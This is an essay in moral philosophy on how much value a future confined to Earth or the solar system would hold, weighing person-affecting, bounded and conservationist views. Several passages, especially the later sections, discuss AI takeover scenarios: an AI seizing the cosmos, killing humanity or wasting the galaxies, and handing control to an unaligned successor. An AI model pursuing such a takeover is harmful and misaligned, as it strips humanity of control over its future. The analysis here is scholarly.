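The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. One of his complaints is that Bostrom, by saying he is only working out what the person-affecting view implies, can disown the conclusions whenever anyone objects, while readers may still take the paper as a case for building superintelligence quickly. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and says that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first.

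Häggström also objects that the models measure people's welfare and mostly ignore their wishes. He suspects the average person would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life that came with a 20% risk of an AI apocalypse, or even a 1% risk. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

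LessWrong readers made similar complaints, and Bostrom answered several of them. He said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered, but he thought it might be part of a more plausible view and that moral views are worth studying one at a time. He conceded that people might well quote the paper as a vague argument for going faster. On who should decide, he replied that a surgeon's patient presumably has the final say, but that analyzing the choice still helps.

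Bostrom also said he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise despite high risk. He thinks the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious approach if people could become safe both individually and collectively.

His defense of studying the view by itself seems fair, since philosophers often work out the consequences of theories they don't fully accept. But this approach also makes the 97% figure of little use by itself. Someone who is only partly confident in the person-affecting view can't determine the right level of risk from these models.

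### Later generations

The person-affecting view has trouble with harm to people who don't exist yet. Suppose an AI treats everyone alive at the takeover very well but gives later generations short, dull lives that are still worth living. If it had treated later generations better, different people would have been born. So the people with dull lives are not worse off than they would otherwise have been, and on the strict view nothing has gone wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

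Some defenders accept this conclusion. Others change the view so that an outcome is worse if the people in it live worse lives than whoever would have lived in their place. This makes the quality of later lives count without making it good to create more people. A confined future could still do well on the revised view, but only if the AI treated every generation well. Defenders could also reply that denying people their freedom wrongs them even if they would not have existed without the regime that does it.

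The view also implies that it doesn't matter whether later generations exist, which is harder to explain away. Suppose everyone alive today lives a long and happy life on Earth but nobody has any more children. On the strict view, this is just as good as a future in which their descendants flourish on Earth for another billion years. But many people would find the end of humanity a terrible loss even if it hurt nobody.

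A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares two cases. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. In the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The two cases are equally good under Bostrom's simplest model, but humanity is sure to continue only in the second. The commenter thinks that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the first case worse. Another commenter suggests that if earlier generations had followed such a view, they might have risked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago.

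The most natural reply is that many living people hope to have grandchildren or want humanity to continue, and a person-affecting view can count it as bad for them if those hopes fail. Bostrom argues that the effects of concern for family on timing roughly cancel out, because old and young people care about each other. Häggström objects that this covers only people already alive, while he also cares about generations to come.

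Even a modest concern for future people changes the results a lot. One LessWrong commenter reran the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. At 20% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

A future confined to Earth could still satisfy people who want humanity to survive or want descendants of their own, but anyone who wants humanity to govern itself or explore the galaxies would lose something they care about, possibly a great deal. If wishes count in this way, that loss is limited by how much those hopes matter to the people who hold them. It doesn't grow with the number of galaxies, and few people would trade their own lives and their families' for the settlement of distant stars.

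## Satiable views, on which value levels off

Even if value has a ceiling, losing the galaxies makes the future worse. How much worse depends on how close humanity could get to the ceiling without them.

### Why value might have a ceiling

Some people accept a ceiling on value to escape fanaticism. If no outcome can be worth more than a fixed amount, a minuscule chance of a grand future can't be worth much either. Others accept a ceiling because a common-sense utopia seems to contain most of what anyone could hope for. *Beyond Existential Risk* appeals to this intuition, suggesting that no future seems so good that a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

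Population ethicists reached a similar idea by another route. The total view leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: however good a population of excellent lives is, some far larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Thomas Hurka (1983) and Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) explored variable-value views, on which extra lives add less as numbers grow. These views come close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones, as *Population Ethics*, a survey article on utilitarianism.net, explains. In Ng's version, a population of *n* people with average wellbeing *a* has the value

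V = *a* × (1 + *c* + *c*² + … + *c*^(n − 1))

where *c* is a little less than 1. The sum in brackets can never exceed 1/(1 − *c*). If *c* were 0.99, the ceiling would be 100 and the 69th person would take the sum past half of it.

A realistic *c* would be much closer to 1, but common-sense utopia is also very large. If it lasted a billion years and always had a hundred billion people, each living for a century, it would contain 10¹⁸ lives. Unless *c* is within about one part in 10¹⁸ of 1, that many lives would bring it near the ceiling. Settling the galaxies would then improve the future only by raising average wellbeing. If people in the best feasible future had lives ten times as good as those in common-sense utopia, common-sense utopia would score about 0.1, no matter how many galaxies it lacked.

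### Where the curve bends

A simpler curve leaves averages out. Let *r* be the number of stars whose resources support flourishing lives, and set the ceiling at 1:

v(*r*) = *r* / (*r* + *k*)

Value reaches half the ceiling when *r* equals *k*. With *k* = 1, the solar system scores 0.5 and ten stars score 0.91. With *k* = 10¹¹, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, the solar system scores about 10⁻¹¹ and the Milky Way scores 0.5. Each value in the table is a fraction of the value of the whole affectable universe, so the best feasible future still scores 1.

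| *k*, in stars | Earth's sunlight | Solar system | Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Earth's sunlight) | 0.5 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 |
| 10²² | 9 × 10⁻³² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A ceiling on value is therefore not enough by itself to give a future confined to Earth a high score. In the bottom row, where the curve bends only at the size of the affectable universe, the scores are only twice those on the total view. Even with *k* = 1, a humanity that keeps only Earth loses almost all of the value it could have had.

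The result also depends on the unit, since someone might count happy people instead of stars. Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion people, would get the 0.8 it has in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* if *k* were 25 billion, about three times the present population. Today's 8 billion people, if all of them were wonderfully happy, would score 0.24. By this measure Earth is big enough, and the sunlight that misses it hardly matters.

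### What could justify a low k

Wanting to avoid fanaticism gives little reason to choose a low *k*. On the curve for stars, a guaranteed solar system is better than a gamble on the whole affectable universe if the gamble's chance of success is below 1/(1 + *k*). A person can therefore turn down a 0.001% chance with any *k* below about 100,000 stars. Turning down the 0.1% chance in *Beyond Existential Risk* requires a *k* below about 1,000 stars, and near that limit common-sense utopia could still lack 99.9% of the achievable value. To give common-sense utopia a value of 0.5, a person has to think it is at least as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

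Many people would probably refuse that coin flip, but intuitions about such large numbers may be mistaken. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) describes a study in which people chose between two programs that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera. They preferred the program in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000, because saving the same number of lives seemed less important in the larger camp. Someone who makes this mistake about galaxies will think that each additional galaxy adds less value than the last when it doesn't.

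The philosopher Larry Temkin's Capped Model, which Beckstead also discusses, offers a better defense of a low *k*. Gymnastics judges give at most 10 points for each event, so a superb routine on the beam can't make up for failing every other event. If justice, freedom, knowledge and beauty each have a maximum in the same way, one well-run planet might come close to all four maximums. But wellbeing would need a maximum too because, as Bostrom pointed out, a single component that keeps adding up across people is enough to outweigh the others. Temkin declines to use his model to cap the value of future generations.

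A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a hard ceiling, since a logarithm also grows more and more slowly. If value grows with log(1 + *r*), the solar system is worth 0.014 and the Milky Way 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse set such views aside because they have the drawbacks of bounded views and, in principle, still lead to fanaticism. But in the real cosmos, someone with this view would turn down any gamble with less than a 1.4% chance of success, which is far from fanatical. The view also makes the solar system worth far more than the total view does, though still very little.

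### A ceiling on the whole universe

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the most natural bounded view to be one that caps the total value of everything that ever exists, including alien life that humans will never meet. On leading cosmological theories, the universe extends far beyond what we can observe from Earth and may be infinite, so they think it very likely that it contains a vast number of other civilizations. If so, humanity could change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so humanity's options rank almost exactly as they would on a linear view.

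The curve above shows how quickly this happens. Let *B* be the number of stars that support flourishing lives elsewhere, and *R* the 10²² stars within humanity's reach. Humanity's contribution is v(*B* + *r*) − v(*B*), and as a share of the most it could contribute, this is

[*r* / (*r* + *B* + *k*)] × [(*R* + *B* + *k*) / *R*]

Without aliens, *k* replaces *B* + *k* in this expression, so each flourishing star elsewhere has the same effect as raising *k* by one. A single flourishing alien galaxy cuts the solar system's score from 0.5 to about 10⁻¹¹, and a large enough alien population cuts it to 10⁻²².

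That result depends on being almost certain about the aliens. Suppose *k* is 1, and someone sees a 1% chance that nobody else ever flourishes and a 99% chance that *B* is 10³⁰. If humanity is alone, an ideal solar system adds 0.5 to the value of the universe. If it isn't, the solar system adds about 10⁻⁶⁰, and even the whole affectable universe adds only about 10⁻³⁸. Nearly all the expected value comes from the 1% chance of being alone, so the solar system still scores about 0.5. (Allowing for intermediate numbers of aliens would lower the score somewhat.) MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore requires more than aliens being very likely. But a defender who gives this reply has to plan as though humanity were alone while believing that it almost certainly isn't.

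Beckstead illustrates this oddity with a case in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid defense system, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a great many people lived wonderful lives long ago in a region of space that nobody on Earth can reach. If the value of the whole universe has a low upper limit, this discovery makes the defense system much less important, a conclusion very few people would accept.

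### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

To avoid this, someone can apply the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. Distant aliens then don't affect the score, and with a low *k* an ideal solar system scores 0.5.

The drawback is a conflict with stochastic dominance, which is roughly the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level. Decision theorists widely accept this principle, as Russell notes in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. The following example illustrates the conflict. A coin flip decides whether distant aliens flourish around ten stars or around none. With the safe plan, humanity gets one star either way. With the risky plan, humanity gets 12 stars if the aliens fail and dies out if they succeed.

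| | Total if the aliens fail | Total if the aliens flourish |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 1 star | 11 stars |
| Risky plan | 12 stars | 10 stars |

The risky plan gives an even chance of 10 or 12 flourishing stars, and the safe plan an even chance of 1 or 11. The principle implies that the risky plan is better for the universe. But if the ceiling applies to humanity's contribution and *k* = 1, the safe plan is worth 0.5 and the risky plan 0.46, the average of 12/13 and 0. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, prove a general result of this kind for people who want to make a difference and are averse to risk. They add that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating, so that the world ends up worse when everybody acts on them.

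Beckstead raises a related problem by comparing two worlds. The first has enormous suffering beyond humanity's reach and happiness within reach, and the second swaps them. If the region beyond reach is much larger, the second world is plainly better, but someone who counts only what lies within reach must prefer the first.

He also suggests that a defender could reply by admitting that the second world is better and treating the ceiling as a limit on what altruists can reasonably aim for, instead of a fact about how good worlds are. This seems the most promising way to keep the view, although it gives up the simple idea that doing good means making the world as good as possible. *Better difference-making views*, a post on repairing such preferences, considers technical changes such as no longer treating inaction as the baseline. Most of these changes can make the choice between two options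 depend on whether a third is available.

### Counting the bad along with the good

Any real future will contain some suffering, and a bounded view needs a rule for weighing it against the good. Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad, in units that cancel one for one on a linear view. Separate counting applies the curve to the good and the bad individually, which gives a value of v(*g*) − v(*b*). Joint counting applies the curve only to the balance, which gives v(*g* − *b*). The table shows what each rule implies with *k* = 1.

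| Future | Separate counting | Joint counting |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal solar system | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² stars, one star's worth bad | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10²² stars, ten stars' worth bad | 0.09 | almost 1 |
| A million galaxies good, a million bad, plus one ideal solar system | almost 0 | 0.5 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse find separate counting more natural and think it makes a great future hard to reach, mainly because of the second row. A flaw of one part in 10²² is tiny, equivalent to about four millionths of a cent out of the world's wealth. But across 10²² stars, it adds up to a whole star system of misery, which is enough to cancel half the value of everything else.

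Badness may not level off, even if goodness does. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia", in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain, and suggests that one ten times as large would be about ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit and badness does not, the survival of a civilization that can fill 10²² stars is worth having only if the chance that it fills them all with suffering is below about one in 10²². This is an argument for extinction, as the paper points out, but also for staying small. If each star's worth of suffering subtracts 1, a civilization that can never leave the solar system is worth having as long as its chance of becoming an infernotopia is below one in three.

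Setting a limit on how bad a world can be would avoid that result but lead to another. If a world already contained enough suffering, adding a vast amount more would hardly make it worse, so a small benefit could justify adding it. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this totally wrong.

Joint counting is much easier to satisfy, because almost any large future with more good than bad gets close to the ceiling. The last row of the table illustrates an objection to it, called scale-tipping. The bliss and misery in two million galaxies balance exactly, so the world is no better than extinction. Adding one pleasant solar system raises the score to 0.5, which seems a strangely large effect for such a small change.

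The total view partly shares this problem, however. It also implies that the two million galaxies cancel out, so that the world with the extra solar system is exactly as good as that solar system alone. If this is hard to believe, the problem is largely with letting bliss cancel misery at all. The ceiling on value only makes that problem more obvious.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that few plausible views are easily satisfied, meaning that on most views only a narrow range of futures gets at least half the achievable value. They seem to be right about separate counting. But a view that is hard to satisfy with a vast future can still be easy to satisfy with a small one. For example, on separate counting with *k* = 1, a solar system with hardly any suffering does better than a civilization of 10²² stars in which two stars' worth goes wrong.

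The score also depends on what the best feasible future is. Suppose that 1% of whatever people build always turns out bad. On separate counting, the ideal civilization would then occupy about ten stars, since further growth would add more bad than good. That civilization would be worth 0.82 and a solar system with the same 1% flaw would be worth 0.49, so the solar system would score 0.6 on the scale where the best feasible future is 1. The bounded views that favor a confined future are therefore more numerous than the label "easily satisfied" suggests, provided that *k* is low and the future contains very little suffering. Even if those views cover only a narrow range of the possibilities, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say of joint counting, the size of that range doesn't determine how much confidence the views deserve.

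### Whether later good counts for less

Beckstead's central objection applies to any ceiling on value low enough to raise the relative value of a future confined to Earth. He defends Period Independence, which is roughly separability applied to time. On this view, after a million good years, another million equally good years add just as much value.

One of his cases, *The Last Colony*, is very close to a future confined to Earth. Civilization has lasted a billion years, and the Sun is about to make Earth uninhabitable. People have one chance to move to another planet, where an equally large population could live equally well for another billion years. The move seems enormously important. But anyone who thinks a billion good years on Earth already come close to the maximum possible value has to say that it barely matters. They may even have to oppose it, since it could go badly wrong and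 could make things only slightly better.

Beckstead admits that a second case favors a ceiling. In *The Very Last Colony*, people have flourished across much of the galaxy for 100 trillion years and could continue for one final billion. Most people would find that extension less important than saving civilization after its first billion years. He suspects they are making the same mistake as in the refugee study, because the final billion years would lengthen history by only 0.001%. He then changes the case so that people discover they could flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If they are already near the ceiling, those years are worth almost nothing, which is very hard to accept.

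A defender could let the ceiling rise with humanity's potential, so that 10⁸⁰ more years would count for a great deal whenever they were possible. Beckstead objects that two identical histories would then differ in value just because people in one had passed up a better option. The proposal also defeats its own purpose when applied to a confined future, because humanity could once have reached 20 billion galaxies, which would put the ceiling far above common-sense utopia.

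A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Beckstead's thesis argued that independence and a ceiling are compatible. The two are compatible if some periods count for less than others. For instance, if each period counts half as much as the one before, all of history can't be worth more than twice its first period. But this makes people's happiness less valuable just because they live later, which few defenders of a ceiling would accept.

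Independence has problems too. Its defenders are under pressure to accept that enough barely worthwhile periods would be better than a long golden age, and in its simplest form it leads to fanaticism. Beckstead grants that no view fits all his judgments. By his comparison on nine test cases, independence without a cap has trouble with two, while a cap that takes effect early has trouble with eight.

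The most developed reply is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that draws on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, lives or experiences add less value when many similar ones exist, and total value has a ceiling because there are only so many worthwhile kinds. In a toy version with nine kinds, endless copies of one kind can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. Events in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy then matter to a present choice only if people there had enormous numbers of experiences very like the ones at stake. Independence therefore nearly holds in ordinary cases, and the exceptions are easier to accept, since it is not absurd to prefer something new if a trillion exact replicas of a society have already existed.

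*The Reified Referent*, a critique of the draft, rejects the idea that a change can make the world better when no individual gains from it. MacAskill answers this objection by comparing the world to a single life. Few people would choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they never got bored, and he thinks the same preference makes sense for the world as a whole. The comparison is appealing, but it will persuade only people willing to treat separate lives somewhat like parts of one life.

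Even if value has a ceiling, a confined humanity could fall far short of it. MacAskill thinks that coming close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He says that even a joyful and highly diverse future could get only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were recognizably human in origin. The solar system may have room for enough variety, since by Bostrom's figures one star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds at a time, enough for ten of each of 10²⁴ kinds. If a few examples of each kind were enough, a humanity with only the solar system could get much of the possible value, but it would need the freedom to create minds utterly unlike its own.

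If each kind needs many examples, the amount of territory matters again. In MacAskill's illustration, it takes 10³⁶ near-copies to get halfway to the limit for a single kind. Getting halfway for all 10²⁴ kinds would then take about 10⁶⁰ lives, a thousand times more than the affectable universe could support in a trillion years. Value would therefore rise almost in proportion to the number of lives, however much of the universe humanity settled, and the solar system's score would again be close to 10⁻²².

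## The view that Earth should be preserved and the rest put to other uses

Some reasons for humanity to keep Earth don't depend on how quickly value levels off. Some philosophers think people should preserve valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. On this view, Earth belongs in the best future, along with its people, animals and landscapes, while other galaxies can serve other purposes.

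### Why keep what could be improved

The best-known defense of the idea is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which describes "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when a replacement would be more valuable. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, lists three grounds for the bias. People may value a thing because of their relationship with it, because it is the particular thing it is, or because they think they should accept some things as they find them. All three grounds seem to apply to Earth, since it is everyone's home, there is only one of it, and nobody designed it.

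Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) discusses Cohen's example of a fine statue. Someone who would happily destroy it to make a slightly better one treats it as a mere container for beauty. Similarly, someone who would replace humanity with a happier species cares more about happiness than about the people who have it.

Nebel doubts that this is enough to justify the bias. A sandcastle and a pleasant sensation are both valuable in themselves, but people have no reason to make the sandcastle last forever, or to prolong the sensation when they could have a better one. Cohen's principle also protects whatever valuable thing exists now, whether or not it is the original. If an AI had already replaced Earth's forests with something else of value, the principle would favor keeping the replacement and give no reason to bring back the forests.

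Nebel considers two alternatives. The first, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, bases the reason to preserve a valuable thing on people's attachment to it, and people can be attached only to things that exist. Nebel prefers the second, which bases the reason on concern for the good of the thing itself. The second view would protect people and animals but probably not a canyon, because nothing is good or bad for a canyon.

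The bias isn't absolute, and it would have to be strong to protect Earth, because giving Earth's sunlight to simulated minds could be a much bigger improvement than replacing a statue with a slightly better one. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases without any special bias if they count historical significance as valuable for its own sake. If so, Earth has value that even a happier replacement would lack, because life began here.

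Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for preventing extinction. One is to maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so the fitting response is to sustain it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups the second reason with Cohen's view because both treat humanity as something to conserve. Conserving humanity doesn't require other galaxies, since humanity could continue for a very long time on Earth alone.

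*‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means, points out that Frick leaves open what counts as humanity's survival. If survival requires only living humans, humanity could survive in a well-kept reserve. If it also requires a civilization that runs its own affairs, an AI that made all the important decisions could end humanity without killing anyone.

Scheffler makes a related claim in a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*. He argues that humanity's survival matters more to people than their own, in the sense that they would find it much harder to treat other things as important if they expected humanity to disappear soon. Someone who plants a forest or writes a history usually counts on later generations to enjoy it, and those generations could all live on one planet.

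These arguments give reasons to keep Earth, but they don't by themselves justify a high score for a future confined to it. Cohen's bias applies even when the replacement is more valuable, so someone who shares it can accept the total view's figures and still refuse to replace humanity. Frick's idea could raise the score if humanity's survival were most of what mattered. But a person can value humanity for its own sake and also think that happy lives in other galaxies would add enormous value.

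### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Seth Baum and Andrea Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute developed a plan that tries to satisfy both conservers and people who want as much value as possible. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), they imagine a genie that grants one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, except its own moral reasoning. If people wished for as much wellbeing as possible, the genie might kill them all, because human bodies are probably not the most efficient way to produce wellbeing.

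Baum and Owe propose a different wish. The genie would preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and would "radically optimize" the rest by rearranging it to produce as much moral value as possible. Baum's *Publications* page lists a paper by Baum alone with the same title, in the April 2026 issue of the journal *Futures*, and describes it as a rough proposal.

The 2022 version leaves open where the boundary lies, what counts as value outside it, and what people do inside it. Baum and Owe think the boundary might be wide enough for humanity to keep the solar system or even the Milky Way.

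The main argument for this view is that the split is a good moral compromise, because the two sides mostly want different places. Life from Earth has barely interacted with the rest of the galaxy, apart from five space probes and what people see through telescopes. Conservers would lose some opportunities for astronomy and space travel, and optimizers would lose a tiny part of the cosmos.

Baum and Owe also suggest that the split might be the best arrangement, not merely a compromise. Preserving a planet might have a finite value that is greater than the gains from optimizing it if the planet is Earth, but not if it is barren. This argument requires valuing a living Earth more than the 4.5 × 10¹⁵ happy simulated minds that its sunlight could power. Someone who gives great weight to nature and history might do that, but not someone who only adds up wellbeing.

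The political argument for this split is that disagreement over how to use the cosmos could lead to war, perhaps even a nuclear war that ended civilization before it reached the stars. The split might be acceptable both to AI developers who want to protect humans and to those who want to optimize everything. Baum and Owe also see value in a process that doesn't force participants to accept something they object to, though most of the beings it affects could not take part. If people couldn't agree on what to optimize, they could divide the outer cosmos and give each set of values a share.

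The split could also limit the damage if people are wrong about morality or technology. An AI told to maximize happiness might misinterpret the instruction and fill the galaxies with worthless smiley faces. If the boundary held, Earth would still be valuable. Baum and Owe think there may also be a case for delaying the decision until people have thought about it more carefully.

Someone who wants to optimize everything will ask why Earth should be exempt. If turning a desert into a forest makes the world better, then turning Earth into something even better should too. Baum and Owe can't reply that humans deserve protection just for being human, because they reject favoritism based on species alone. They have some sympathy for the objection and admit they can't definitively refute it.

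Other critics would leave the whole cosmos alone, because they value natural processes even on lifeless worlds or think it presumptuous to impose Earth's values on other planets. Baum and Owe answer that turning Earth into a dead planet would be almost unthinkable, while turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. This won't persuade a consistent conserver, who may oppose both changes because each destroys something valuable that already exists. Cohen's principle also applies to lifeless planets if they are valuable for their own sake.

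Baum and Owe call their overall case "strong but not definitive". They also suggest adding reserves around any inhabited planets that explorers discover, since the reasons for sparing Earth may apply there too.

### What a total utilitarian would give up

Bostrom made a similar proposal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI that does whatever is morally right and discovers that this means maximizing pleasure minus suffering. It might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, which would probably kill everyone alive. He suggests setting aside a small preserve for humans and animals, perhaps the Milky Way, and turning everything else into hedonium. He is inclined to prefer this, though he admits that this preference doesn't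 give morality absolute priority.

Häggström objects that a tiny fraction of the cosmos can still be an immense loss. On his illustrative figures, the preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings when the same galaxy could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. What happens in other galaxies is the same either way, so he compares using it to justify the choice to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. But he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doubts only that this preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

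The objection seems right if value adds up across galaxies. A total utilitarian with full control would have no reason to set aside the Milky Way. But the small fraction matters if sparing humanity makes the rest of the plan more likely to succeed. Suppose the cosmos has a 50% chance of going to its best use if nobody reserves any of it, and reserving a share *ε* raises that chance by *δ*, perhaps by preventing a war. Ignoring any value inside the reserve, a total utilitarian should accept the split when:

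(0.5 + *δ*) × (1 − *ε*) > 0.5

For small shares, *δ* has to be only slightly more than half of *ε*. The table uses Ord's estimates of available power.

| What humanity keeps | Share of the endowment | Increase in probability that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Solar system | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Milky Way | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% of everything | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

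Even the Milky Way would be worth giving up for a 1 in 2 billion improvement in the odds.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose the split in the last row. They expect some digital minds to be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans can. Such minds could multiply in minutes, think thousands of times faster than people, and enjoy pleasures that don't fade with boredom. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

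- Humans get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans the rest is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find this split at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything for themselves. Both sides could therefore gain by making the split more likely and making it less likely that either side gets everything.

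The 90% figure is a judgement, but it fits the logarithmic curve used earlier for the person-affecting view, on which 0.01% of the endowment provides about 90% of the welfare that all of it would. That 0.01% is about two million galaxies, and on the same curve Earth's sunlight provides only 18%, so the figure doesn't imply that Earth alone would be nearly as good.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the paper for defining super-beneficiaries as individuals but counting large numbers as one way to create them. The distinction doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, who considers only total welfare. But someone who compares the strength of individual claims may deny that a trillion digital minds with modest needs have a better claim to Earth than the people living there.

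A split that looked fair in advance is harder to defend morally once the digital minds exist, because it keeps resources from beings who vastly outnumber humans, could benefit more from those resources, and may matter just as much. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a special privilege for humans could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They tentatively defend the arrangement as a practical compromise, comparing it to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as disabled people and white rhinos. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it, but designing them to agree may also be objectionable.

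Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, defend a more general principle called epsilon-magnanimity. If a tiny fraction of the available resources can satisfy a value, and people object to that value only because of the resources it would use, then a very rich world should set aside that fraction for it. They compare this to foreign aid from an extremely rich country. If 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, the most important thing is that it gives something. Preserving Earth is a natural candidate for this kind of generosity.

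### If the rest goes to waste

The Earth-Cosmos Binary, Bostrom's preserve and the 99.99% split all assume that somebody puts the rest of the cosmos to good use, but an AI that took control might not. If it filled the other galaxies with something worthless, a total utilitarian would score the 99.99% split at 0.0001 at most, instead of 0.9999. The score for a future in which humanity kept only the Milky Way would fall from just below 1 to at most a billionth.

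The moral compromise then fails, because conservers get their planet but optimizers get practically nothing. The political case mostly fails too, because optimizers would have no reason to agree to a split if they knew the rest would go to waste. However, an agreement they had already made in good faith might still have prevented a war.

The claim that the split is the best possible arrangement also fails, but part of the reasoning behind it still holds. If a living Earth is worth more than an optimized one, it is certainly worth more than one covered in smiley faces. Epsilon-magnanimity still applies too, because whoever controls the galaxies can spare Earth while giving up almost nothing, whatever they do with everything else.

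The argument from uncertainty becomes more important, since Baum and Owe designed it partly for this kind of failure. They caution that some failures would also breach the boundary and destroy what was inside. Even a secure Earth preserves only what is on it. A total utilitarian would see very little value in that compared with the rest of the cosmos, though someone who wants humanity and its home to continue would value it highly.

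The reasons for conserving humanity don't depend on what happens elsewhere. But Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other earthly beings "may be objectionable and unwise", and compares it to personal selfishness. Conservers can avoid this objection by caring about valuable things everywhere, including any alien life.

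For people who also value untouched stars and planets, it matters a great deal whether an AI ignores the rest of the cosmos or takes it apart. A total utilitarian would consider empty galaxies and galaxies that an AI has filled with smiley faces equally worthless. But someone who wants to preserve the whole cosmos could think that a future where humanity thrives on Earth and the rest of the cosmos stays untouched is close to the best possible.

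## What becomes of the rest of the cosmos

On linear views, an ideal solar system scores only about 10⁻²² if the rest of the cosmos is wasted. But whoever gets the rest could do far more good or harm than humanity could at home.

When humanity loses a galaxy, the value lost is only the difference between what humanity would have achieved with it and what its new owner achieves. If another civilization uses the galaxy just as well, no value is lost. The table shows three cases, each with an ideal human society in the solar system. As before, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

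| What happens to the rest | Value of the rest | Value of the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| It stays empty, or an AI fills it with worthless things | 0 | 10⁻²² |
| An AI civilization achieves 1% of the best possible value | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Suffering outweighs happiness by the same amount | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The second future is 10²⁰ times as good as the first, and the third is far worse than extinction. The happiness of people on Earth makes no visible difference to the value of either. This largely holds even for someone nearly sure that the rest will go to waste, because a one-in-a-billion chance of the second future is worth 10⁻¹¹ in expectation, or 100 billion ideal solar systems. So people who hold a linear view and rank prospects by expected value should judge a confined future almost entirely by what they expect to happen elsewhere.

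### Christiano's good successors

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, asked when people should be content to let an unaligned AI have the universe. An AI is unaligned, in his sense, if it isn't trying to do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

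Christiano warns that an AI may be conscious, so that people should care how they treat it, and still do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies. Optimists compare AIs to children who grow up to have strange tastes of their own. Christiano thinks it is just as realistic to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximizes something like profit.

Christiano's candidate for a good successor is a civilization that evolves inside a computer simulation. Before handing over control, people would test whether its members would do the same for a simulated civilization of their own. If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would have to risk extinction. Christiano admits that this is crazy and hopelessly impractical. But if it would work in principle, an AI doesn't have to be aligned to be a good successor.

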